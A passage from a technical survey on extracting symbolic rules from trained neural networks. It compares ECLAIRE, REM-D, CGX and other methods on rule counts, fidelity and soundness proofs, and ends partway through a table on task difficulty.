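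The choice of tree learner also affects running time and the number of rules. On letter recognition, replacing C5.0 with CART cut ECLAIRE's time from 473 to 100 seconds but increased its rules from 1,219 to 3,706. The pedagogical version with CART took 1.7 seconds, produced 1,094 rules and had practically the same fidelity as ECLAIRE with CART.

### The cost of reading

The next table gives the average number of rules from the main experiments, with the average number of conditions per rule in brackets.

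| Task | PedC5.0 | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 (0) | 87 (3.0) | 3,337 (4.5) | 9,150 (4.8) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 22 (3.3) | 48 (2.8) | 1,573 (5.4) | 4,141 (5.5) |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 13 (2.8) | 30 (2.5) | 71 (5.0) | 599 (7.8) |
| MAGIC | 58 (3.6) | 396 (3.8) | 3,617 (5.4) | 5,143 (5.4) |
| MiniBooNE | 151 (6.0) | 1,485 (5.8) | 1,183 (5.2) | 263 (4.4) |
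| Letters | 468 (7.5) | 1,219 (5.4) | 13,144 (10.1) | 16,203 (10.1) |

ECLAIRE produced two to ten times as many rules as PedC5.0 on every task except XOR, where PedC5.0 learned nothing. Its 30 to 48 rules for the breast cancer tasks are few enough to read. On MiniBooNE, it took 49 minutes to extract 1,485 rules, and reading them at ten seconds each would take a person about four hours. Working out how the rules vote on a particular input would take longer.

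The DeepRED variant's rule counts vary about as widely between runs as REM-D's. On MAGIC, the variant's mean count is 5,143 with a standard deviation of 9,799, so an analyst who extracts rules once could get far fewer or far more rules than the mean. Large rule sets also take a long time to apply, which caused some configurations of REM-D and the DeepRED variant to exceed the six-hour limit.

A short rule list can also result from too much pruning. The DeepRED variant had only 263 rules on MiniBooNE, fewer than the other two decompositional methods, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe its rules and REM-D's as overpruned, with poor results on the test data.

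A method that extracts rules quickly can still produce far more of them than a person can read. For a network with 20 yes/no features, a computer can list all 1,048,576 possible inputs and the network's answers in seconds. The list is sound and complete, but too long to be useful to a reader.

Sometimes the extraction method makes the rule set longer than necessary. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules for the XOR task, although four rules with two conditions each describe the labels and the network matched those labels about 97% of the time. In other cases, the rule language makes the rule set long. The unit that needs at least ten of its 20 inputs has 184,756 on-rules in plain AND/OR form but only one M-of-N rule. The eight-input parity network needed 128 plain rules, and a 20-input version would need 524,288, regardless of how fast the extraction method is.

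## Which rules can be guaranteed to hold

A surrogate can match the network on every input in a large test and still contain false rules. Suppose a network has 20 yes/no features, which allow 1,048,576 possible inputs, and an extracted rule is wrong about exactly one of them. A test with 10,000 random inputs will miss that one about 99% of the time. High average fidelity can also hide the errors that matter most. On the car data, the simplified TREPAN tree that Lal and Mithal tested had high fidelity overall but reproduced fewer than half of the network's mistakes.

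A proof of soundness must show, for each rule, that the network gives the rule's answer on every input that satisfies the rule's premise. One way is to query the network on all of those inputs. The other is to find a property of the network that lets a single query or calculation check many inputs at once, which usually requires looking at the weights.

### Querying every input

*Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, by Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, describes "full exploration", a purely pedagogical method for networks with yes/no inputs. It runs every possible input through the network and, whenever the output is "yes", writes a rule that lists each feature as present or absent. Inputs without a rule get "no". The rules are sound and complete, but the method is practical only with few features and writes far more rules than necessary.

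Mayer-Eichberger (2006), in *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*, gives an example with three inputs, p, q and r. The network answers "yes" unless all three have the same value. Full exploration produces six rules with three conditions each, but three shorter rules are enough:

- IF p and not q THEN yes
- IF q and not r THEN yes
- IF r and not p THEN yes

Moving the "not" to the other condition in each rule gives a second set of rules that is just as short and also exactly right. Two analysts could therefore give different explanations of the same network and each prove theirs correct.

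Lehmann and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the rules don't need "not". In that case there is only one irredundant rule set, which is also the shortest. Rules can do without "not" only if adding a feature to an input never turns a "yes" into a "no". The algorithm for this case goes through the inputs in order of how many features are present, starting with none. If P alone gets a "yes", the algorithm writes "IF P THEN yes" and doesn't need a separate rule for P and Q together.

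### Letting one query settle many inputs

The same property can reduce the number of queries as well as the number of rules. In the two-layer network whose hidden unit has the total z = 3P + 2Q + 2R − 2S − 3.5, the answer is "yes" when that unit's activation is above 0.75. P, Q, R and "not S" each push the answer towards "yes", whatever the other inputs are. If an input gets a "yes", so must any input that meets the same conditions and more, and if it gets a "no", so must any input that meets only some of the same conditions.

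A search can start with the input that meets all four conditions and work down:

| Conditions the input meets | Queries | Answer | Other inputs this settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1 | yes | none |
| P and two others | 3 | yes | none |
| Q, R and not S | 1 | no | the seven that meet only some of these three |
| P and one other | 3 | no | the one that meets only P |

Eight queries are enough to determine the network's output for all sixteen inputs. They prove that the network outputs "yes" exactly when P is true and at least two of Q, R and "not S" are true. Subset search got one of these inputs wrong because it treated the hidden unit as either on or off. The query-based search avoids this error because it uses the output of the whole network, which already reflects a partly active hidden unit.

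*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) bases its method on an ordering of the input vectors. Pruning rules use this ordering to skip parts of the search, as with the eight of sixteen inputs skipped in the table. Simplification rules then shorten the extracted set. In this example, an analyst could merge the three rules that each add a different pair of conditions to P into the single "at least two" rule.

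Garcez and colleagues prove that their search is sound and complete for what they call regular networks. Roughly, a network is regular if its weights make each input push the answer in only one direction. They describe the search as pedagogical because it uses the network's answers to whole inputs, but the proof also relies on knowing the direction in which each input pushes. Someone who made the same eight queries without knowing these directions would learn nothing certain about the network's answers to the other eight whole inputs. The analyst can get the directions from the signs of the weights, which makes the method eclectic under the definitions used here.

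How many queries the ordering saves depends on the network. Suppose there are 20 features and each can only push the answer towards "yes". If the network answers "yes" only when at least 19 are present, 210 queries are enough to prove the rule, covering the 20 inputs with exactly 19 features and the 190 with exactly 18. If the threshold is ten features, the proof needs 352,716 queries, about a third of all possible inputs.

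### When an input pushes both ways

In general, an input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. Suppose the first hidden unit is on when P is present and Q is absent, the second is on when Q is present and P is absent, and the network answers "yes" if either is on. Adding P changes a "no" to a "yes" when Q is absent but a "yes" to a "no" when Q is present, so no ordering of the inputs works for the whole network.

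Each unit still responds to its own inputs in a fixed direction. Garcez and colleagues show that non-regular networks always contain such regularities in their subnetworks. They therefore apply the search to each subnetwork separately, which makes this part of the method decompositional. They then combine the resulting rules in a way that keeps them sound.

In an earlier report on the same method, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) say that "we have to drop completeness" to keep soundness for non-regular networks.

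The network with P, Q, R and S shows why a method that guarantees soundness can lose completeness when it combines subnetworks. The output unit's total is 4h − 3, where h is the hidden unit's activation. If the rules for the hidden unit only establish that h is above 0.5, the total could be barely above −1, so the method can't produce any "yes" rule. It avoids the false rule that subset search produced, but leaves out all four inputs that do get a "yes".

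Even if every rule in an incomplete list is true of the network, a reader shouldn't add "otherwise no" at the end, because that default is another rule that nobody has proved. The pruned lists from NN2Rules had a false default, although their other rules were true.

Soundness also doesn't guarantee that a rule list covers much of the network's behavior, since even an empty list is sound. A method with a soundness proof therefore still needs experiments. Garcez and colleagues tested theirs on standard examples and real-world problems, and report that the rules can reach very high fidelity. That suggests the missing rules need not reduce fidelity much in practice, but it doesn't restore the guarantee of completeness.

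Mayer-Eichberger aims to recover both properties for networks whose units output exactly 1 or −1. For each unit, he calculates the smallest combinations of inputs that make it fire and the smallest that prevent it. He then combines the units' rules, removing redundant and contradictory ones. Because these units have no values in between, "on" and "off" describe them fully and the substitution loses nothing. He also says decompositional methods perform better than pedagogical ones but often lose soundness or completeness. This is almost the reverse of the usual claim about fidelity, and the example with h suggests that the type of activation can matter more than whether the method is decompositional or pedagogical.

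### Proving a rule by looking for an exception

Thrun's validity interval analysis can prove a rule even when the inputs are continuous and exhaustive querying is impossible. It assumes that the rule has an exception and tries to show that this leads to a contradiction:

1. Give every unit an interval that contains all the activations it might have. Set the input intervals to match the rule's premise.
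2. Set the output interval to the values that would give a different answer from the rule.
3. Work forwards. Calculate the lowest and highest total each unit could receive from the layer below, and narrow its interval if possible.
4. Work backwards. Use the limits on each layer to narrow the intervals in the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until an interval has no values left or nothing changes.

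Steps 3 and 4 use linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The activation function is not linear, so Thrun first converts each limit on a unit's activation into a limit on its total. If an interval becomes empty, the rule has no exceptions and therefore holds. Lal and Mithal's summary wrongly treats an empty result as proof that the rule is false.

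Suppose a network has one input, x, between −2 and 2, and two hidden units, h1 = sigmoid(x) and h2 = sigmoid(−x). The output total is h1 + h2 − 0.9, and the answer is "yes" when it is above 0. The two activations always add up to 1, so the output total is always 0.1 and the answer is always "yes". A single forward pass of intervals can't prove this because it bounds each hidden unit separately. Each unit can be as low as 0.12, so the pass gives the output total a lower bound of 0.24 − 0.9 = −0.66.

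The backward step makes the difference. If the answer were "no", h1 + h2 would be at most 0.9. Since each unit is at least 0.12, neither could be above 0.78, and this requires x to be between −1.27 and 1.27. With x in that range, each unit is at least 0.22, so neither can be above 0.68, and so on:

| Round | Highest value left for h1 and h2 | Values left for x |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.88 | −2 to 2 |
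| 1 | 0.78 | −1.27 to 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.76 to 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.48 | none |

In the fourth round, the limit on h1 requires x to be at most −0.08, while the limit on h2 requires it to be at least 0.08. No x meets both limits, so the rule has no exceptions. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without querying the network.

The analysis can also fail to prove a true rule. Suppose x and y are each between −1 and 1, the hidden units are sigmoid(x), sigmoid(y) and sigmoid(−x−y), and the answer is "yes" when the sum of the hidden units is above 1.3. The sum is never below 1.41, so the answer is again always "yes". Assuming a "no" lowers the third unit's upper limit from 0.88 to 0.76, but this doesn't narrow the range of x or y, so the process stops without a contradiction. Thrun explains that linear programming handles each layer separately, so the limits are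 wider than necessary. To refute a rule, the analyst needs an input that satisfies the premise and gets a different answer.

The procedure checks rules but doesn't generate them, so Thrun suggests several sources. The analyst can start from a single training example, which is trivially a correct rule about itself, and widen its intervals as long as the analysis can still prove the rule. The analyst can also start from the rule "everything belongs to this class" and split each rule that can't be proved into narrower ones, or train a decision tree on the same data and check the tree's rules. An analyst with access to the weights could also check the rules of a tree fitted to the network's answers, which would give a pedagogical surrogate a proof of soundness.

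Every step uses the weights, so the method isn't pedagogical under the definitions used here, although Lal and Mithal class it that way.

### Proven rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested his method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. The arm's workspace overlaps the table it stands on, so some joint positions would damage the robot. He trained the network on 8,192 examples and looked for rules that separate safe positions from unsafe ones. He started each new rule from a random joint position that no earlier rule covered.

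One proven rule says that the arm is safe if the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less. The other three joints can be at any angle, and the rule covers 17.1% of all joint positions. Many later rules were much narrower:

| Rules extracted | Joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space, which doesn't fit these figures.

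The later rules cover small areas near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Because that boundary is curved and each rule describes a box, no finite number of rules can cover every position, even with full access to the weights and a proof for every rule. Thrun doubts that compact, accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

The proofs are also about the network, not the arm. If the network predicts that the tip is above the table when the tip would actually hit the table, a rule that calls this position safe is still sound. Using such rules to protect the robot also requires evidence that the network is accurate.

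### Why NN2Rules is exact

Intervals record each unit's range but not how the units vary together, so a single forward pass did not show that h1 and h2 always add up to 1. NN2Rules keeps a formula for each unit in terms of the network's inputs. When it adds two units together, anything that cancels out in the network also cancels out in the formula. Within each region it finds, the formula gives exactly the network's output total, and the regions together cover every input, so the rules are both sound and complete.

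This guarantee holds only for networks with piecewise linear hidden units such as ReLU, categorical features and two possible answers.

Even with ReLU units, the rules and the network must treat ties the same way. In the tomato example, Lal and Mithal count an output of exactly 0.5 as "ripe", but their general description requires more than 0.5. No tomato gives exactly 0.5, so the difference has no effect there. On another network, it could make a rule wrong about an input exactly on the boundary.

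Since the derivation already guarantees 100% fidelity, measuring it in experiments mainly checks the program for mistakes.

### Checking a finished rule

Wurm asks how hard it is to check a rule that someone has already extracted. In his framework, a rule requires the output to meet one condition whenever the input meets another. The conditions can be intervals for single features, linear inequalities that combine several features, or M-of-N expressions.

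For ReLU networks, checking any of these types is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that is quick to verify, and the co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Like NP-hard problems, they probably have no fast algorithm.

A rule is false if it has an exception. With continuous inputs, Wurm describes an exception by listing which ReLU units are on and which side of each boundary in the rule the input and output lie on. Once this list is fixed, every remaining condition is linear, so a computer can quickly check whether a matching input exists. Large networks can have too many lists to try, however. Nine ReLU units have at most 512 on/off patterns, which a computer can check one by one, but a hundred units can have up to 1.3 × 10³⁰.

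To show that the problem is hard, Wurm turns 3SAT into a question about a rule. 3SAT asks whether any assignment of true and false meets a whole list of three-part requirements such as "P or not Q or R". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and uses a function f that returns its argument, cut off at 0 and 1. A few ReLU units can calculate it:

f(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1))

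The network then works in three stages:

1. For each variable x, one unit calculates f(2x − 1), which stands for "x is true", and another calculates f(1 − 2x), which stands for "x is false". At most one of them is above 0.
2. For each requirement, a unit adds up the three values it mentions and applies f to the sum.
3. With q requirements, the output is ReLU(sum of the requirement units − (q − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every requirement unit is at 1.

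The rule to check is "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1". If some assignment meets all the requirements, entering it as zeros and ones gives an output of 1, so the rule is false.

Inputs between 0 and 1 can meet all the requirements only if some assignment of true and false does too. Suppose P is 0.75, Q is 0.25 and R is 0.5. The units for "P is true" and "Q is false" are both at 0.5 and the unit for "R is true" is at 0, so the unit for "P or not Q or R" reaches 1. Rounding P to true and Q to false also meets that requirement. In general, a requirement unit can reach 1 only if at least one of its three values is above 0, and rounding makes that part of the requirement true. The rule therefore holds exactly when no assignment meets all the requirements, so a fast way to check rules would also solve 3SAT quickly.

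Thrun verified extracted rules in 1995, although Wurm later wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried this before. Thrun's analysis finds some proofs fairly quickly but misses some true rules. This is consistent with Wurm's result, which explains why a method that always gives the right answer is unlikely to be fast on every network.

The result of checking a rule against the network's weights is equally valid whether the rule came from TREPAN or from the weights, because the check doesn't depend on how the rule was found. NN2Rules doesn't need a separate check for the networks it was designed for, since its derivation is already a proof, though this moves the work into the derivation. Surrogates from black-box methods usually lack a proof because nobody has checked them against the weights. Their rules may still be sound, and an analyst can check this on a small network.

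### Contradictions and missing answers

Wurm also considers sets of rules that are not tied to a particular network. A set is consistent if some network could obey every rule in it, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. Exhaustiveness is close to completeness as defined here. For rules about intervals, linear inequalities or M-of-N conditions, checking either property is co-NP-hard.

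If two rules cover the same input but give different answers, at least one of them is false for the network. ECLAIRE and REM-D settle such conflicts by voting. The vote may give the network's answer, but the conflicting rules still can't all be sound, so a reader shouldn't quote one of them as a fact about the network.

Wurm's last theorem shows that if a finite set of these rules exactly determines the numerical output of a ReLU network with continuous inputs, the network must give the same output for every input. Any ReLU network whose output varies has some small region where the output rises or falls steadily and each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. Someone could change the output slightly inside that region, using only values the network already produced there, and all the rules would still hold. The rules therefore can't have determined the network's output exactly.

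For example, if a network predicts house prices, rules can correctly state that certain houses cost between £200,000 and £250,000, but no finite list of such rules gives the exact price for every house. This problem does not arise if the network only classifies houses as cheap or expensive, because the output has just two possible values.

All of these results assume exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so a proven rule could fail for an input whose output total is extremely close to the threshold.

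### What a random sample can support

When a proof would take too much computation or the weights aren't available, random queries can support a weaker guarantee. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on at least 1% of inputs. The chance that n independent random queries all miss the disagreement is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. An analyst who finds no disagreement in 299 queries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than 1% of inputs.

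More generally, to support an error rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ, the number of queries must satisfy:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

| Error rate below | Queries for 95% confidence | Queries for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers apply regardless of the network's size, architecture or number of features, and whether the surrogate came from the weights or from queries. The test can allow one disagreement if the analyst plans for it, but it then needs 473 queries to support the same 1% limit at 95% confidence.

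The 95% describes the test, not the particular surrogate. If analysts ran this test on many surrogates with error rates of 1% or more, at most about one in twenty would pass.

The guarantee covers only the distribution the queries came from, so testing 300 tomatoes from a shop that never sells small red ones doesn't show how the network classifies small red tomatoes.

The analyst must also choose the surrogate before making the test queries, so queries used to fit it don't count. Suppose someone builds 100 surrogates, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 299 inputs. On average, about five will pass, but their true error rate is still 1%. The simplest solution is to choose one surrogate first and then test it on 299 new inputs. Alternatively, the analyst can divide the permitted 5% risk among the 100 candidates. Each must then pass 757 queries, and all the candidates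 can share the same ones.

A good result for the whole surrogate is weak evidence that a rarely applied rule is correct. If a rule covers 0.5% of inputs, a sample of 299 will contain only one or two of them, and the rule could be wrong every time without pushing the overall error rate above 1%. To test that rule, the analyst needs 299 random inputs that satisfy its premise. Even if the rule matches the network on all 299, it could still be wrong on up to 1% of the inputs it covers, which is more than 5,000 inputs for a rule that covers half of the inputs to a network with 20 yes/no features.

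## How fidelity is measured and how the two approaches compare

A high fidelity score doesn't always mean that a surrogate explains the network well. The analyst may have picked the surrogate because it did well on the inputs used to compute the score, or the network may give one answer so often that almost any surrogate would match it.

### A test procedure

The same procedure works for surrogates from either approach:

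1. Divide the available inputs into three parts. Fit the surrogate on the first, choose its settings on the second, and measure fidelity on the third. Keep the network's own training examples out of the third part.
2. Find out how often the network gives its most common answer on the test inputs. A surrogate that always gives that answer has this fidelity without explaining anything.
3. Report fidelity separately for each of the network's answers.
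4. Repeat the extraction with different splits and random seeds. To compare two methods, give both the same networks and splits, and report the difference on each split.
5. Report the number of rules and conditions beside the fidelity.
6. Test again on inputs unlike the training data, and report that score separately.

Published comparisons often skip some of these steps. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, for example, chose each method's settings on the test data. On the tumour-type task, they tried 14 values of C5.0's minimum node size for ECLAIRE and PedC5.0, but only three for REM-D and the DeepRED variant. With 1,695 cases, the standard error of a fidelity near 89% is about 0.75 percentage points. If 14 equally good settings had independent errors, the best would look about 1.3 points better than it is, and the best of three about 0.6 points better. The real effect is probably smaller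 because neighbouring settings produce similar rules, but the methods differ by only 0.1 points on this task.

The same task shows why class balance matters. One tumour type accounts for 91.3% of the cases, so a rule that always predicts it is more accurate than any rule set in the paper's comparison, and slightly more accurate than the network (91.2%). The rule and the network must both be right on at least 82.5% of cases, so the rule's fidelity to the network is at least 82.5%. The paper doesn't give the rule's exact fidelity, which makes it hard to know whether a fidelity of 89% is good.

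Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an AUC of 77.4% for ECLAIRE and 72.5% for PedC5.0, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They calculated AUC from the true labels, so the difference shows that ECLAIRE's rules are better at separating the tumours. The researchers take it as a sign of higher fidelity, but it doesn't measure how closely the rules match the network.

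A simple alternative is to calculate fidelity separately for each of the network's possible answers, then average the results. If a network outputs "no" for 95% of inputs, a surrogate that always outputs "no" has 95% fidelity overall but an average of 50%, because it matches every "no" and misses every "yes". Another option is the F1 score for "yes" answers, which ignores cases where both output "no" and so can be far below or above plain agreement. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) gives both measures for rules that imitate language models used as judges. A baseline method had 34% agreement and an F1 of 0.15 on one dataset, and 61% agreement and an F1 of 0.75 on another.

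Repeated runs guard against a lucky or unlucky result. *xDNN(ASP)* tested ECLAIRE on the XOR task and reported an accuracy of 99.5% on one split and about 65% on another, with the same network design.

The differences between methods on each split matter more than each method's own spread. Suppose one method scores 88%, 90% and 92% on three splits, and another scores 89%, 91% and 93%. Each method's scores vary by four points, but the second method is one point ahead on every split. Separate averages and standard deviations would not show that the lead is consistent.

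Fidelity should be reported with rule counts because a larger surrogate can usually imitate more of the network. *ReasonX* (2026), for instance, uses a tree of depth three that matches a non-neural model on 92.1% of held-out cases, and notes that a deeper tree would have higher fidelity but more complex rules. Comparisons are fairer when the surrogates are the same size. *J-Miner* (2026), for example, compares rules for language-model classifiers at equal numbers of features. Occasionally one method has both higher fidelity and fewer rules. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), two methods extracted rules from graph networks using trees of the same depth. On a citation dataset, one had 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules and the other had 78.6% with 318.

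None of the head-to-head comparisons below includes a test away from the training data. XOR comes closest, because its features are spread evenly over their whole range, so ordinary test inputs cover the input space. On real data, an analyst could hold back extreme cases, as Kodavanti and colleagues did, or shuffle feature values between examples to create new combinations. Some of those combinations may be impossible in practice, so they should be scored separately.

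### When fidelity and accuracy disagree

Zhou noticed the conflict between fidelity and accuracy in a pedagogical algorithm that he had developed with colleagues. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse. For a network with two possible answers, simple arithmetic shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let a_N be the network's accuracy, a_R the rules' accuracy and F the fidelity, all on the same inputs:

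|a_N + a_R − 1| ≤ F ≤ 1 − |a_N − a_R|

The upper limit holds because any difference in accuracy must come from inputs on which the two models disagree. If both models are usually right, fidelity falls to the lower limit when they are never wrong on the same input.

Similar accuracy therefore doesn't establish high fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* treats fidelity as the closeness of the two accuracies. Its most accurate rules for XOR were right on 94.0% of cases and the network on 96.3%, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of cases. On a harder version of the task, with accuracies of 82.8% and 92.1%, the possible agreement ranges from 74.9% to 90.7%.

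The limits can also expose mistakes in published figures. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.9% for their MiniBooNE network, and an accuracy of 91.4% and a fidelity of 94.6% for ECLAIRE's rules. These numbers can't all be right, because with a 6.5-point gap in accuracy, fidelity can be at most 93.5%. The network's accuracy is most likely the error, since the paper reports the same value and spread for the receptor-status network.

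High accuracy can be a sign that rules leave out part of the network's behaviour. In *CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023), the black-box method CGX-ped produced XOR rules with 96.7% accuracy and 92.4% fidelity. The rules disagreed with the network on 7.6% of test inputs but were wrong on only 3.3%, so on at least 4.3% of inputs the rules were right and the network was wrong. More than half of the disagreements were therefore network errors that the rules did not reproduce.

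CGX-dec, a version of CGX that also uses hidden layers, was tested on the FICO task of predicting whether homeowners will repay a credit line. Its rules had 92.4% fidelity but only 71.4% accuracy, because the network itself was right just over 70% of the time.

### ECLAIRE against a black-box tree

In their 2021 experiments on running times and rule counts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared the fidelity of PedC5.0 with that of three decompositional methods. For each of the six tasks, they tried several fully connected networks and kept the design with the best test performance. The networks had two to five hidden layers. All four extraction methods used C5.0 to learn their rules, so the comparison partly isolates what the hidden layers contribute. The table gives average fidelity and its standard deviation.

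| Task | PedC5.0 | DeepRED variant | REM-D | ECLAIRE | ECLAIRE minus PedC5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0 ± 0.2% | 88.1 ± 4.0% | 88.2 ± 3.1% | 91.4 ± 2.4% | +38.4 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0 ± 1.2% | 92.3 ± 2.4% | 92.3 ± 2.1% | 94.7 ± 0.2% | +1.7 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3 ± 1.0% | 89.3 ± 4.6% | 89.4 ± 2.7% | 89.4 ± 1.8% | +0.1 |
| MAGIC | 85.4 ± 2.5% | 81.0 ± 1.7% | 81.1 ± 1.7% | 87.4 ± 1.2% | +2.0 |
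| MiniBooNE | 94.1 ± 0.4% | 86.4 ± 2.4% | 87.3 ± 2.1% | 94.6 ± 0.3% | +0.5 |
| Letters | 60.3 ± 3.4% | 4.1 ± 0.3% | 4.0 ± 0.4% | 55.7 ± 4.3% | −4.6 |

REM-D and the DeepRED variant, two of the three decompositional methods here, had clearly higher fidelity than PedC5.0 only on XOR. They tied with it on tumour type and had lower fidelity on the other four tasks. These results don't support the usual claim, which Lal and Mithal repeat, that decompositional methods have higher fidelity.

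ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than PedC5.0 on five of the six tasks, but its average advantage is almost zero when XOR is excluded. It also used more rules on every task, which could explain part of its lead. On MAGIC, MiniBooNE and Letters, fidelity differed far more between ECLAIRE and the DeepRED variant than between ECLAIRE and PedC5.0. The comparison did not include NN2Rules, which is exact by design on the networks it covers.

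The Letters results also depend heavily on the rule learner. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated that task with CART:

| Method on Letters | Fidelity with C5.0 | Fidelity with CART |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box tree | 60.3 ± 3.4% | 85.2 ± 0.5% |
| ECLAIRE | 55.7 ± 4.3% | 85.3 ± 0.7% |
| ECLAIRE*, which adds the network's inputs | 64.7 ± 2.7% | 88.8 ± 0.4% |

Changing the learner raised the black-box method's fidelity by 25 points and ECLAIRE's by 30. With CART, using the hidden layers instead of the inputs changed fidelity by 0.1 points.

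ECLAIRE*, the eclectic version, scored 3.6 points higher than the black-box tree with CART, several times the spread. This is some of the better evidence that hidden layers can add useful information. But ECLAIRE* had about 4,800 rules that voted on each input, while the black-box method had about 1,100. Voting alone might account for much of the improvement, so a fairer comparison would be with several black-box trees that vote, each fitted to a different sample of the network's outputs.

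### One learner with and without hidden layers

Hemker and colleagues built two versions of their method, CGX, around a learner called column generation. The learner turns numerical features into yes/no conditions, such as x1 > 0.5, and combines them into a short list of premises. The prediction is "yes" if any premise holds. Trying every combination of conditions would take too long, so the learner starts with a few premises and uses a linear program to choose the best set, with penalties for extra premises and conditions. A second calculation looks for a new premise that would improve the result, and the two steps alternate until it finds none.

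CGX-ped fits this learner to the network's answers. CGX-dec then tries to correct the result:

1. Start with CGX-ped's rules and mark the training examples on which they disagree with the network.
2. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict these disagreements from the layer's activations.
3. Replace each of these rules with the premise about the network's inputs that matches it best.
4. Add the new rule only if it raises fidelity.

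CGX-dec is eclectic by the definitions used here because it combines a black-box surrogate with hidden activations, though Hemker and colleagues call it decompositional. The next table compares the two versions of CGX with two other black-box learners, RIPPER and Bayesian Rule Sets (BRS), over five splits.

| Task | RIPPER | BRS | CGX-ped | CGX-dec | CGX-dec minus CGX-ped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
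| XOR | 53.5 ± 3.9% | 91.3 ± 2.0% | 92.4 ± 1.1% | 92.4 ± 1.1% | 0 |
| MAGIC | 91.9 ± 0.9% | 84.6 ± 2.1% | 90.4 ± 1.7% | 91.5 ± 1.3% | +1.1 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 86.5 ± 2.2% | 90.9 ± 1.2% | 93.7 ± 1.1% | 94.7 ± 0.9% | +1.0 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 86.7 ± 3.7% | 81.7 ± 2.1% | 89.1 ± 3.6% | 89.6 ± 3.6% | +0.5 |
| FICO | 88.8 ± 2.8% | 84.8 ± 2.3% | 91.1 ± 0.1% | 92.4 ± 0.2% | +1.3 |

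Adding hidden layers raised average fidelity by at most 1.3 points, while the three black-box learners differed from one another by at least six points on every task. RIPPER (1995) had the highest fidelity on MAGIC, ahead of CGX-dec and well ahead of ECLAIRE's 87.4%, but it needed 152 rules, while CGX-dec averaged 7.4.

The gap between the two CGX versions is smaller than at least one of the reported spreads on every task except FICO. Using hidden layers may still help, because CGX-dec starts from CGX-ped's rules and may improve on them by a similar amount on every split. Hemker and colleagues don't report the differences for each split, so readers can't check this.

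CGX-dec's higher fidelity than CGX-ped is weak evidence that looking inside the network helps. CGX-dec keeps a rule only when fidelity rises, so it can never score below CGX-ped on the examples used for that check. It also gets a second attempt at the cases that CGX-ped got wrong. A useful control would give CGX-ped the same second attempt, learning to predict its errors from the raw inputs instead of the hidden layers. Without that control, the gain could come partly or entirely from correcting errors rather than from looking inside the network.

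### What XOR says about the learner

XOR produced by far the largest gap in the 2021 comparison. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of the first two features, which range from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. Knowing only one of these features doesn't help, because the answer then depends entirely on the other.

Because C5.0 chooses one test at a time, a useful test on x1 looks no better than a test on one of the eight irrelevant features, so PedC5.0 learned nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also left on C5.0's winnowing option, which removes seemingly uninformative features before growing the tree. This may have made things worse, since the two relevant features look uninformative on their own.

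Hidden layers help because they can give C5.0 easier functions to learn. If a hidden-layer rule holds only when x1 is high and x2 is low, each condition is informative by itself, so C5.0 can find both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had predicted that pedagogical methods would fail on XOR because they don't use the hidden layers.

The later results show that the learner caused the failure. BRS and CGX-ped use only the network's inputs and outputs, yet their fidelity was 91.3% and 92.4%, about the same as ECLAIRE's 91.4%. Both evaluate whole premises. The premise "x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5" covers a quarter of the inputs, all with the same correct answer, so a learner that evaluates the two conditions together can easily detect that they are useful. RIPPER, which also builds its rules greedily, did about as badly as C5.0.

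Even a tree that tests one input at a time doesn't always fail on XOR. *xDNN(ASP)* trained a tree with Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, on the true labels of the same kind of data, and the tree classified 84.4% of cases correctly. If such a tree happens to split on x1 early, x2 becomes highly informative in both branches.

On some problems of this type, the black-box approach would fail even with a better rule learner. On Zilke and colleagues' hand-built parity network, any premise that leaves out an input is uninformative, so a learner that considers conditions together would fail just as C4.5 did. DeepRED's advantage on that network therefore came from using the hidden layers.

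### Do hidden layers help more on harder tasks?

Hemker and colleagues conclude that pedagogical methods are sufficient for easy tasks but that using the hidden layers helps more as tasks get harder. They measure difficulty by the network's error rate. The next table lists network accuracies to test this claim. The accuracies come from the 2021 paper, which used the same numbers and sizes of layers, except for the approximate FICO accuracy, which comes from the CGX paper.

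| Task, easiest first | Network accuracy | Gain from hidden layers in CGX |
|---|---|---|
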